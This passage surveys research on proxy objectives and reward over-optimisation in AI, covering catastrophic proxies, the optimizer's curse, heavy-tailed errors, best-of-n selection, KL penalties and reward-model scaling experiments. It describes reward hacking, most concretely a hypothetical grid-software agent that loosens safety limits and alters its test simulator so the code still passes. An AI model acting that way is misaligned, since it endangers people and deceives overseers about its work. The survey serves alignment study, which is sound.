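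The tolerable error also depends on how far ahead an agent plans. If the proxy is wrong by up to α at each step, the errors over 100 steps can add up to 100α. Errors in an agent's model of the world can grow faster still, even if its objective is perfect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the predicted probability of any event at the next step is off by at most 0.001. A rule of thumb in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that, for an agent that looks about 10 steps ahead, no policy can beat another by more than about 0.1 in the model and also lose to it by more than about 0.1 in reality, out of a possible total of 10. At 100 steps, the rule excludes only reversals larger than 10, out of a possible 100.

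Winter Cross argues in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026) that it is probably infeasible to guarantee that a proxy is accurate everywhere, because a change in only one small region can break the guarantee. A practical test samples some states and measures how often the proxy is wrong.

### Small errors on average

Cross and colleagues study what can pass such a test. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function, the proxy, meets some standard of similarity to true utility. They then deploy the agent, which optimises the world with ever more power.

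The optimiser starts from a probability distribution over states, which it leaves unchanged at zero power. As its power grows, the expected proxy score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies on states with scores close to the maximum. A proxy is *catastrophic* if, for every initial distribution and every optimiser of this kind, expected true utility approaches its lowest possible value as power grows. It is *η-catastrophic* if expected true utility ends up at or below some level η.

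The simplest case is a world with finitely many states. True utility and the proxy both use a scale from 0 for the worst imaginable state to 1 for the best, and the test guarantees that they disagree in at most a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, so that none has a true utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β is large enough to allow one wrong state. Such a proxy matches true utility everywhere except in the worst state, which it rates 1, so maximising it selects the worst state.

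Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction, where an agent controls two switches. Ideally, both trains go straight on. If one turns, there is a delay, and if both turn, they crash. The last three columns of the table follow a standard optimiser, which starts with equal probabilities, multiplies each state's probability by e^(*kû*), where *k* is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

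| State | True utility | Proxy | *k* = 0 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |

Expected true utility falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.006, even though the proxy is exactly right about three of the four states. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and an error about one of them could lower expected true utility just as much.

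Perfect states give some protection. If people rated "both go straight on" at 1, the faulty proxy would have two maxima, and some optimisers would choose the harmless one. To be catastrophic, a proxy would also have to rate the perfect state too low, which means errors on two of the four states. In general, if true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy needs one more error than there are perfect states. But this protection depends partly on the strict definition of "catastrophic", which excludes a proxy that ties the perfect state with the crash, even though some optimisers would still crash the trains.

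In a continuous world, no standard of this kind is strict enough. A state is now a point in *n*-dimensional space with each coordinate between 0 and 1, and the true utility and the proxy are continuous functions that take every value from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if the probability that it differs from the true utility by more than α at a random state is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for any true utility and any positive α and β, a catastrophic proxy passes.

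They build the proxy in three steps. First they trim the highest and lowest values of true utility by at most α/2, which the test permits, so that no state scores 1. Then they add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst state and another elsewhere that falls to 0, so that the function still covers the full range. Finally they narrow both spikes until the probability that a random draw lands in either is below β. The resulting proxy has its only maximum at the worst state. In one dimension with evenly spread draws, two spikes with a radius of 0.0002 take up at most 0.08% of the world, so the proxy passes a test that requires agreement in 99.9% of cases.

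Testing the worst state directly would not help much, because the spike could sit right beside it, where true utility is almost as low.

### The right features at the wrong exchange rates

A designer might instead try to build a proxy that includes every feature people care about and rises with each one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover such a proxy. Cross and colleagues call it a *tradeoff proxy*, because it can differ from true utility only in how much of one feature it accepts in exchange for another.

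The optimiser then ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states where no feature can increase without another decreasing. This helps by ruling out pure waste. But if the range of feasible states is bounded, every point on the frontier is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy therefore exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

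Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and customers' satisfaction. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Suppose *m* is the number of meals and *s* is satisfaction, both at least zero, and the budget keeps *m*² + *s*² at or below 100. Let true utility be *m* + 2*s*.

| Proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
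| *m* + 2*s* (correct) | 4.5 | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| 2*m* + *s* | 8.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 10*m* + *s* | 9.95 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| *m* + *s*²/40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last proxy always rises with satisfaction, but the first few points of satisfaction add so little that giving up meals for them never raises the overall score. The agent therefore serves as many meals as it can while leaving customers as dissatisfied as possible, and true utility falls to its lowest value on the frontier. True utility can't fall further, as it would if the restaurant were empty, because the agent could then raise its proxy score by serving meals. The agent could reach the lowest true utility of all only if the feasible range were oddly shaped, so that no alternative to the worst state was higher in every feature.

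Moderate errors in the weights do moderate damage here. Swapping the two weights loses about a fifth of the attainable utility, while losing about half requires a weighting of ten to one or an unusual curve. Cross also mentions that each feature could be one person's welfare, in which case maximising an objective that gives some weight to everyone's welfare could still completely sacrifice one person for the benefit of the rest.

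### From possible to likely

The results on hackable pairs and catastrophic proxies show that bad proxies exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. For a proxy to be fully catastrophic, its error has to peak exactly where true utility is lowest. An error that peaks in a random place leads the optimiser to a random state, which may still be bad but is seldom the worst.

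The construction is less contrived than the word "spike" suggests. In ten dimensions, a ball with a radius of 0.25 is half as wide as the world but fills only about 2.4 millionths of its volume. A proxy could be wrong throughout a region that wide, and a tester who drew a thousand states at random would almost certainly miss it.

Calculating how likely a catastrophic proxy is requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible function. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, so one could assume that functions with shorter computer programs are more likely. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and according to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, one can choose a language that makes catastrophe as likely or as unlikely as one wishes. Cross suggests looking for a language in which the functions a real learning algorithm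 tends to produce have short programs. Until somebody finds one, whether training yields harmless proxies has to be tested by experiment.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to reach a stronger conclusion. They ask how much information about true utility a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. If that is more information than any designer could supply, almost every proxy is dangerous.

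Their result applies to objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them, so it would not cover an agent trained to imitate human actions. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and maximises the proxy.

They define catastrophe by comparing an agent that acts at random with one that competently pursues an arbitrary goal. The random agent achieves little but also breaks little, as when an untrained humanoid robot falls over. The competent agent may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A result is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between the values these two agents achieve. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens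 the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a disastrous blackout. A designer could forbid these specific changes but could not rule out every similar way of exploiting the proxy.

Their first theorem is a lower bound:

*I*(*u*; *û*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*t* ‖ *b*).

The left side is the *mutual information* between true utility and the proxy, measured in bits. The designer's message to the agent must be at least this long, whether it consists of code, written rules or people's choices between pairs of outcomes. On the right, *t* is the safety threshold. The baseline *b* is the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. If about one outcome in 2,700 were worth 1 and all others were worth 0, *b* would be 0.01.

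D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability *t* and one with probability *b*:

D(*t* ‖ *b*) = *t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*)).

The accuracy a proxy needs to be safe to maximise is roughly the information needed to raise the result of one choice from the baseline to the threshold. It increases only logarithmically as good outcomes become rarer.

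The other factor depends on *p*, the *attainability* of outcomes. This is the probability that an agent which knows its environment and aims for a particular outcome brings it about, averaged over the environments it might face. If this probability differs between outcomes, *p* is the highest value.

Marklund and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why attainability matters. Every outcome gets a random label from 1 to a million, and the environment makes only the outcomes with one label attainable. The designer does not know which label it will be. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest among those with the attainable label, so the top-ranked outcome within each label has to be good for most of the million labels. Information about outcomes with one label is useless for the others, so the designer's message has to cover each label separately, like a contingency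 plan with a million entries.

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the calculation is

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits. Since a choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices. That is a great deal of work for human raters, but the same amount of information fits in a computer file of less than 300 kilobytes. Lowering the baseline to one in a million would raise the total to only about 9 million bits, while lowering the attainability to one in a billion would raise it to 2.3 billion.

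Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more information. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might take millions or billions of terabytes.

The terabyte figure is the weaker part of this estimate. By the estimate's own formula, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description. If one record in 2,700 is safe, 11 or 12 bits are enough to identify one. A terabyte would be needed only if about one record in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. Safe records may be that rare among raw logs, because almost every random string of characters is gibberish. But a short rule could exclude most gibberish, and the first theorem does not account for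 such rules.

### What the independence assumption hides

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about an almost identical one. It also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable. People's preferences are not like this, and reward models are useful because they can generalise from their training examples.

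Marklund and colleagues give a partial answer in a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound has the same form, except that *p* is now the attainability of a whole cell, meaning the chance that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in it.

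They argue that this may change very little, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in similar circumstances. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all, and the environment involves no chance, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. The bound in the worked case then stays at 2.3 million bits.

The opposite assumption is that outcomes are attainable independently of one another. If each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%. The factor 1/*p* then falls from a million to about 1.6, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes. If the agent can't produce one particular set of logs from a well-run grid, it can often produce another that is just as good.

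Marklund and colleagues leave generalisation between cells to future work, and this is the larger omission. Someone who rejects an outcome because it kills people will reject countless others for the same reason, even if those outcomes have little else in common. A safe proxy also never needs more information than a complete description of true utility, so if a million bits could describe everything people care about, a safe proxy would need at most a million. The model treats the value of every cell as a separate fact, and so assumes that no short description exists.

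The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows where one cell ends and the next begins, so the bound does not include the information the designer would have to supply to specify this. Drawing those boundaries requires knowing which differences between outcomes matter to people, and a proxy can easily be wrong about that.

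## Why searching harder selects for errors in the proxy

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser does harm by moving scarce resources away from features that the proxy omits. Even where nothing is scarce, a search can go wrong by picking the option with the highest score. If we again write the proxy as true utility plus an error, *û* = *u* + *e*, a search that compares more options can find larger errors.

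### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Suppose several people bid for an item that is worth $10 to each of them. Each bids their estimate of its value, and the estimates are right on average. The winner is still likely to overpay, because the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the idea to anyone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one that looks best. In their simplest case, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who relies on it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment is smaller when some alternatives really are better than others. When the true values are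 one standard deviation apart, the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the highest estimate may still be the best decision anyone can make, but the estimate will be too optimistic. This error is common even among specialists. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* over a decade and found that all but two estimated the benefits of a new policy with a method prone to the winner's curse.

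An optimiser makes worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. The article *Goodhart's Curse* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates are typically off by $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by $100. An optimiser that picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten.

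Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful agent that maximises a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy exceeds true utility, even if the proxy is right on average. These errors are in the definition of the goal, so the agent can't remove them by learning more about the world.

### A thousand options with normal errors

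Suppose a search compares 1,000 options. True utility and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 1,000 averages about 4.6. Given a score *s*, the expected true utility is

E[*u* | *û* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*u*) / (Var(*u*) + Var(*e*)) = *s*/2.

So about 2.3 of the winner's 4.6 points are real and the other 2.3 are error. The error of a randomly chosen option is as likely to be negative as positive, but the winner's is almost certainly positive.

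The search still finds a much better option than a random pick, which is worth 0 on average. The option with the highest proxy score is worth about 2.3 on average, compared with about 3.2 for the best of the 1,000. The proxy therefore achieves 71% of what a perfect measure would, and that percentage is the correlation between proxy and true utility, here 1/√2. Comparing more options improves the winner further. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional effect, in which the score overstates a real gain.

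### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are less rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Formally, exp(*tx*) × P(*e* > *x*) goes to infinity for every positive *t*. A distribution without this property is *light-tailed*. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, in which the probability shrinks like 1/*x*³ for example, are heavy-tailed.

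Suppose true utility is still normally distributed, but the error now has the density 2/(π(1 + *e*²)²), a rescaled Student's *t* distribution with the same mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The probability of an error above 5 is then about 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a normal error. The table gives averages for the top-scoring option.

| Options compared | Score, normal error | True utility, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | True utility, heavy-tailed error |
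|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With ten options, heavy-tailed errors make little difference. With 1,000, they produce a winner that scores much higher but is worth much less. With a million, the winner is worth little more than a random option. True utility therefore peaks and then declines as the number of options grows, while the score keeps rising. This over-optimisation happens without any competition for resources.

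The result depends on the most likely way to reach a high score. If true utility and error are both normally distributed, a score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from an even split, 2.3 and 2.3, as from an error of 4.6 and a true utility of 0. With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 8.3 is more than 300 times as likely to come entirely from error as from an even split. When a single huge error explains the score, the score gives almost no information about true utility.

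Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They model optimisation as keeping only the options that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit, and they assume that true utility and error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense) and sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, expected true utility returns to its average over all options. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. It is milder than what Cross and colleagues call a catastrophic proxy, which drives true utility to its lowest possible value. If instead the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit.

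An exponential error falls between the two. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) combines an exponential error with a true utility spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, true utility rises and then levels off, so further optimisation neither helps nor harms. With a power-law error, true utility rises and then falls back to its starting level.

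El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective an optimiser can safely be when the error has a power-law tail and true utility is bounded. Selection starts to do harm at roughly the top √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of options, where *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and true utility. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When true utility also has a power-law tail, the harm may not start until selection is much stricter, and if that tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy remains an excellent guide.

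### Best-of-*n* selection

Language model developers run this kind of search directly in *best-of-n* selection. A model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

The amount of optimisation has a simple formula. Suppose no two answers get the same score, and let *F* be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given one. Selection makes that answer *n* × *F*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the original model:

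KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten samples give 1.4 nats, 1,000 give 5.9 and a million give 12.8, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that the formula is an upper bound where ties are possible. According to *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), best-of-*n* comes close, under some assumptions, to the highest expected reward that any policy can reach with the same KL divergence. Results about best-of-*n* are therefore informative about training too.

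### Why a small KL divergence does not rule out large errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to raise its reward-model score. They usually penalise KL divergence from the original model, hoping that a model that has barely changed can't have gone far wrong. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors undermine this hope. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence from the first arbitrarily close to zero.

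To construct it, pick a very high score *t* and raise the total probability of all scores above *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. This adds at least about *c* to the average, because a probability of *c*/*t* now falls on scores above *t*. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(*c*/*t*) × log[(*c*/*t*) / P(score > *t*)].

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the cost shrinks to nothing as *t* increases.

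With the heavy-tailed error from the table, an error above 10,000 has a probability of about 2 in 10 trillion. A policy that produces such an error once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves like the original model, raises the average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.02 nats, about a tenth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two samples. If the error were standard normal, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

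If true utility is light-tailed and the KL divergence is close to zero, average true utility must stay close to that of the original model. When the proxy is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have a very high proxy score and a very small KL divergence with no real improvement in true utility. Another theorem extends the construction to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

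These theorems prove that such policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that the KL divergence is more likely to grow than vanish as the penalty weakens. Best-of-*n* can't reach the extreme policies with a modest number of samples, because it makes an answer at most *n* times as likely. The positive result, that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit, holds if error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper bound.

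### When the size of the error depends on the option

Independence is the least realistic of these conditions. An answer that flatters the user may gain its score precisely because it is less accurate.

For normal distributions, dependence does little harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to have any covariance *c* with true utility. If *a* is the variance of true utility and *b* that of the error, the real share of a very high score is

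(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this equals the one half from the first example. The numerator is the covariance between proxy and true utility, so if they are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the result.

Real errors can have light tails without following a joint normal distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-*n* as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Most answers that score above 1 are correct. Above 2, correct and wrong answers are equally common,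 and above 5, more than 99% are wrong, because the wrong answers' scores vary more.

Kwa and colleagues make a similar point with an error that averages zero at every level of true utility. True utility is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for options whose true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Options in that range get almost all the highest scores, so selecting for higher scores can't raise true utility without limit. True utility tends to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the options in that range nearest 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.

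Joshua Gans's *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that looks reliable but selects the worst option. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward for each is 0.6 times its quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that raters liked.

| Answer | Probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
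| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality correlate at 0.88, and the reward ranks the two ordinary answers correctly. But the rare third answer has the highest reward and the lowest quality. Gans shows that as RLHF's KL penalty weakens, the trained model eventually gives only that answer, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

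The same three answers also show how best-of-*n* goes wrong. With four samples, average quality rises to 0.84, because the system usually finds the first answer and rarely the third. With 20 samples, the third answer appears in one run out of three, and average quality is 0.73, slightly lower than without selection. With 100 samples, it is 0.47. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point after which more selection lowers true reward. In other cases, true reward may only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise as selection increases.

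El-Mhamdi and Hoang report a more elaborate simulation, in which a recommender system adapts to a user whose tastes shift with what the system recommends. The proxy underestimates how strongly the tastes shift. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and true utility have a correlation of 0.8. The best version has a true utility of about 56,500, but the version with the highest proxy score has a true utility of 986.

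Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible results of optimising a proxy ever harder into four classes:

- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays informative among the top-scoring options, and true utility approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation among the top-scoring options fades to zero, but true utility still approaches its maximum. The example with normal errors belongs here.
- *Weak*: true utility stays below some level short of its maximum, as with an independent, heavy-tailed error.
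- *Strong*: true utility falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which proxy and true utility become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong effect, true utility is never negative, and large errors are likely only when true utility is close to zero. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for nearly worthless options. Surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes true utility fall faster here, because a large error then requires true utility to be even closer to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that expected true utility can fall towards minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. In their construction, the error has a heavier tail for worse options, which can be arbitrarily bad. Checking the error's average and variance would not reveal the difference in tails, because the error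 averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility.

### What a Bayesian optimiser can correct

To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler proposed starting with a prior, a view of how good the options are likely to be, and moving each estimate towards it, shrinking noisier estimates more. In the example with 1,000 options and normal errors, this means halving every score. The winner's predicted value drops from 4.6 to 2.3, which on average matches its true value.

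Halving every score, however, does not change which option ranks first. An optimiser that treats all the scores as equally reliable makes the same choice as before, but forecasts the value of that choice more accurately. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore treats estimating the winner's value and choosing the best option as separate objectives that need different corrections.

Shrinkage does change the choice when the optimiser has information about which scores are less reliable and shrinks those more. Suppose it chooses among Arbital's ten actions, using a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20. It keeps 99% of an estimate that is typically off by $2, but less than 4% of one that is typically off by $100. The highest of the noisy estimates, typically about $96, shrinks to less than $4, so the optimiser chooses one of the actions worth $10.

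Knowing the shape of the error's tail can also be enough to choose well. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, an option that scores about 3 has an expected true utility of 1.5, while one that scores 8.3 has about 0.5. A Bayesian who knew this would pass over the highest score and choose an option that scores near 3. But this knowledge is hard to get, because the relevant errors are rare and may be of a kind the designers never considered.

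Arbital's article describes the same problem in an AI system that treats its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people want and avoids options where its uncertainty is high. A wide search will favour options where the system underestimates its uncertainty. The system may also become certain of the wrong thing. If its designers define human values as whatever a brain scan shows people want most, it might conclude with confidence that they want heroin, and would then no longer treat their protests as evidence against its plan.

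### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

The few measurements available suggest that reward models have light tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses by the chat model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a language model writes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to add heavy-tailed errors artificially.

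A sample of 16,000 responses would most likely miss a type of output that occurs once in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average and was extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence, about as much as picking the best of 1.7 million samples, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a better search might find larger errors.

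Both reward models are small by current standards, and rewards from other sources may behave differently. For example, the natural reward for a trading agent is its profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but the reward would then no longer reflect the full size of the largest gains and losses.

Light-tailed scores also don't prove that reward models are safe to optimise. The scores measure the proxy, not its error, although heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in them. More importantly, the reassuring theorem requires the error to be independent of true utility. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in reward models, which should not have happened if the models' errors had been both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, though they say the reward models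 in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

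## How reward over-optimisation is measured

Measuring over-optimisation requires scoring the same behaviour twice, once with the proxy and once with a measure close enough to true utility to count as the truth. The proxy score is available throughout training, but developers usually lack a trustworthy true score, or they would train on it directly. Each experiment therefore has to find a substitute. The best-known experiment did this for reward models.

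### How human comparisons become a training target

To build a reward model, developers have a language model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They repeat this many thousands of times. Then they take a language model, give it an output that is a single number *r*, and fit that number to people's choices. Wang and colleagues describe the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

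P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring output to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Developers then freeze the reward model and make its score the target of RLHF or best-of-*n* selection, so the reward model's errors become gaps in the objective. People compared only a small sample of answers, mostly of the kind the original model tended to write, so the score for any other answer is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, even if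 every rater judged correctly. The language model then keeps lengthening its answers beyond anything the raters saw.

### A large model in place of the human

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning. They scored the results with the gold model but did not use those scores in the optimisation.

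The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α measures how fast the true score improves early on, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying various shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

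The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at

*d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at

*d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β*d*.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-*n* then peaks at *d* = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Halving β doubles the gain at the peak and moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. With a reward model this good, nobody using best-of-*n* would see the decline. In reinforcement learning, the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so it is even more sensitive to changes in β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

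Reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* can't be compared by KL divergence alone. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

They attribute the decline mainly to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect, since independent, normally distributed noise alone would not make the gold score fall.

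### What size and data change

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, but in reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit came from a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

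Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and *p* the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

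The first term in the minimum exists because a policy that diverges from the original by *K* nats can't raise the average reward by more than σ√(2*K*). The second exists because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt, and that number limits how far the best of them is above average. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many justify only about 2.3 more nats.

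Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, fitted the highest gold score with an R² of 0.992. Log *M* fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, while √*M* reached only 0.803. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula, although the results for larger proxies did favour √(log *M*). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that the original model had already written, so they haven't tested the formula in a training run.

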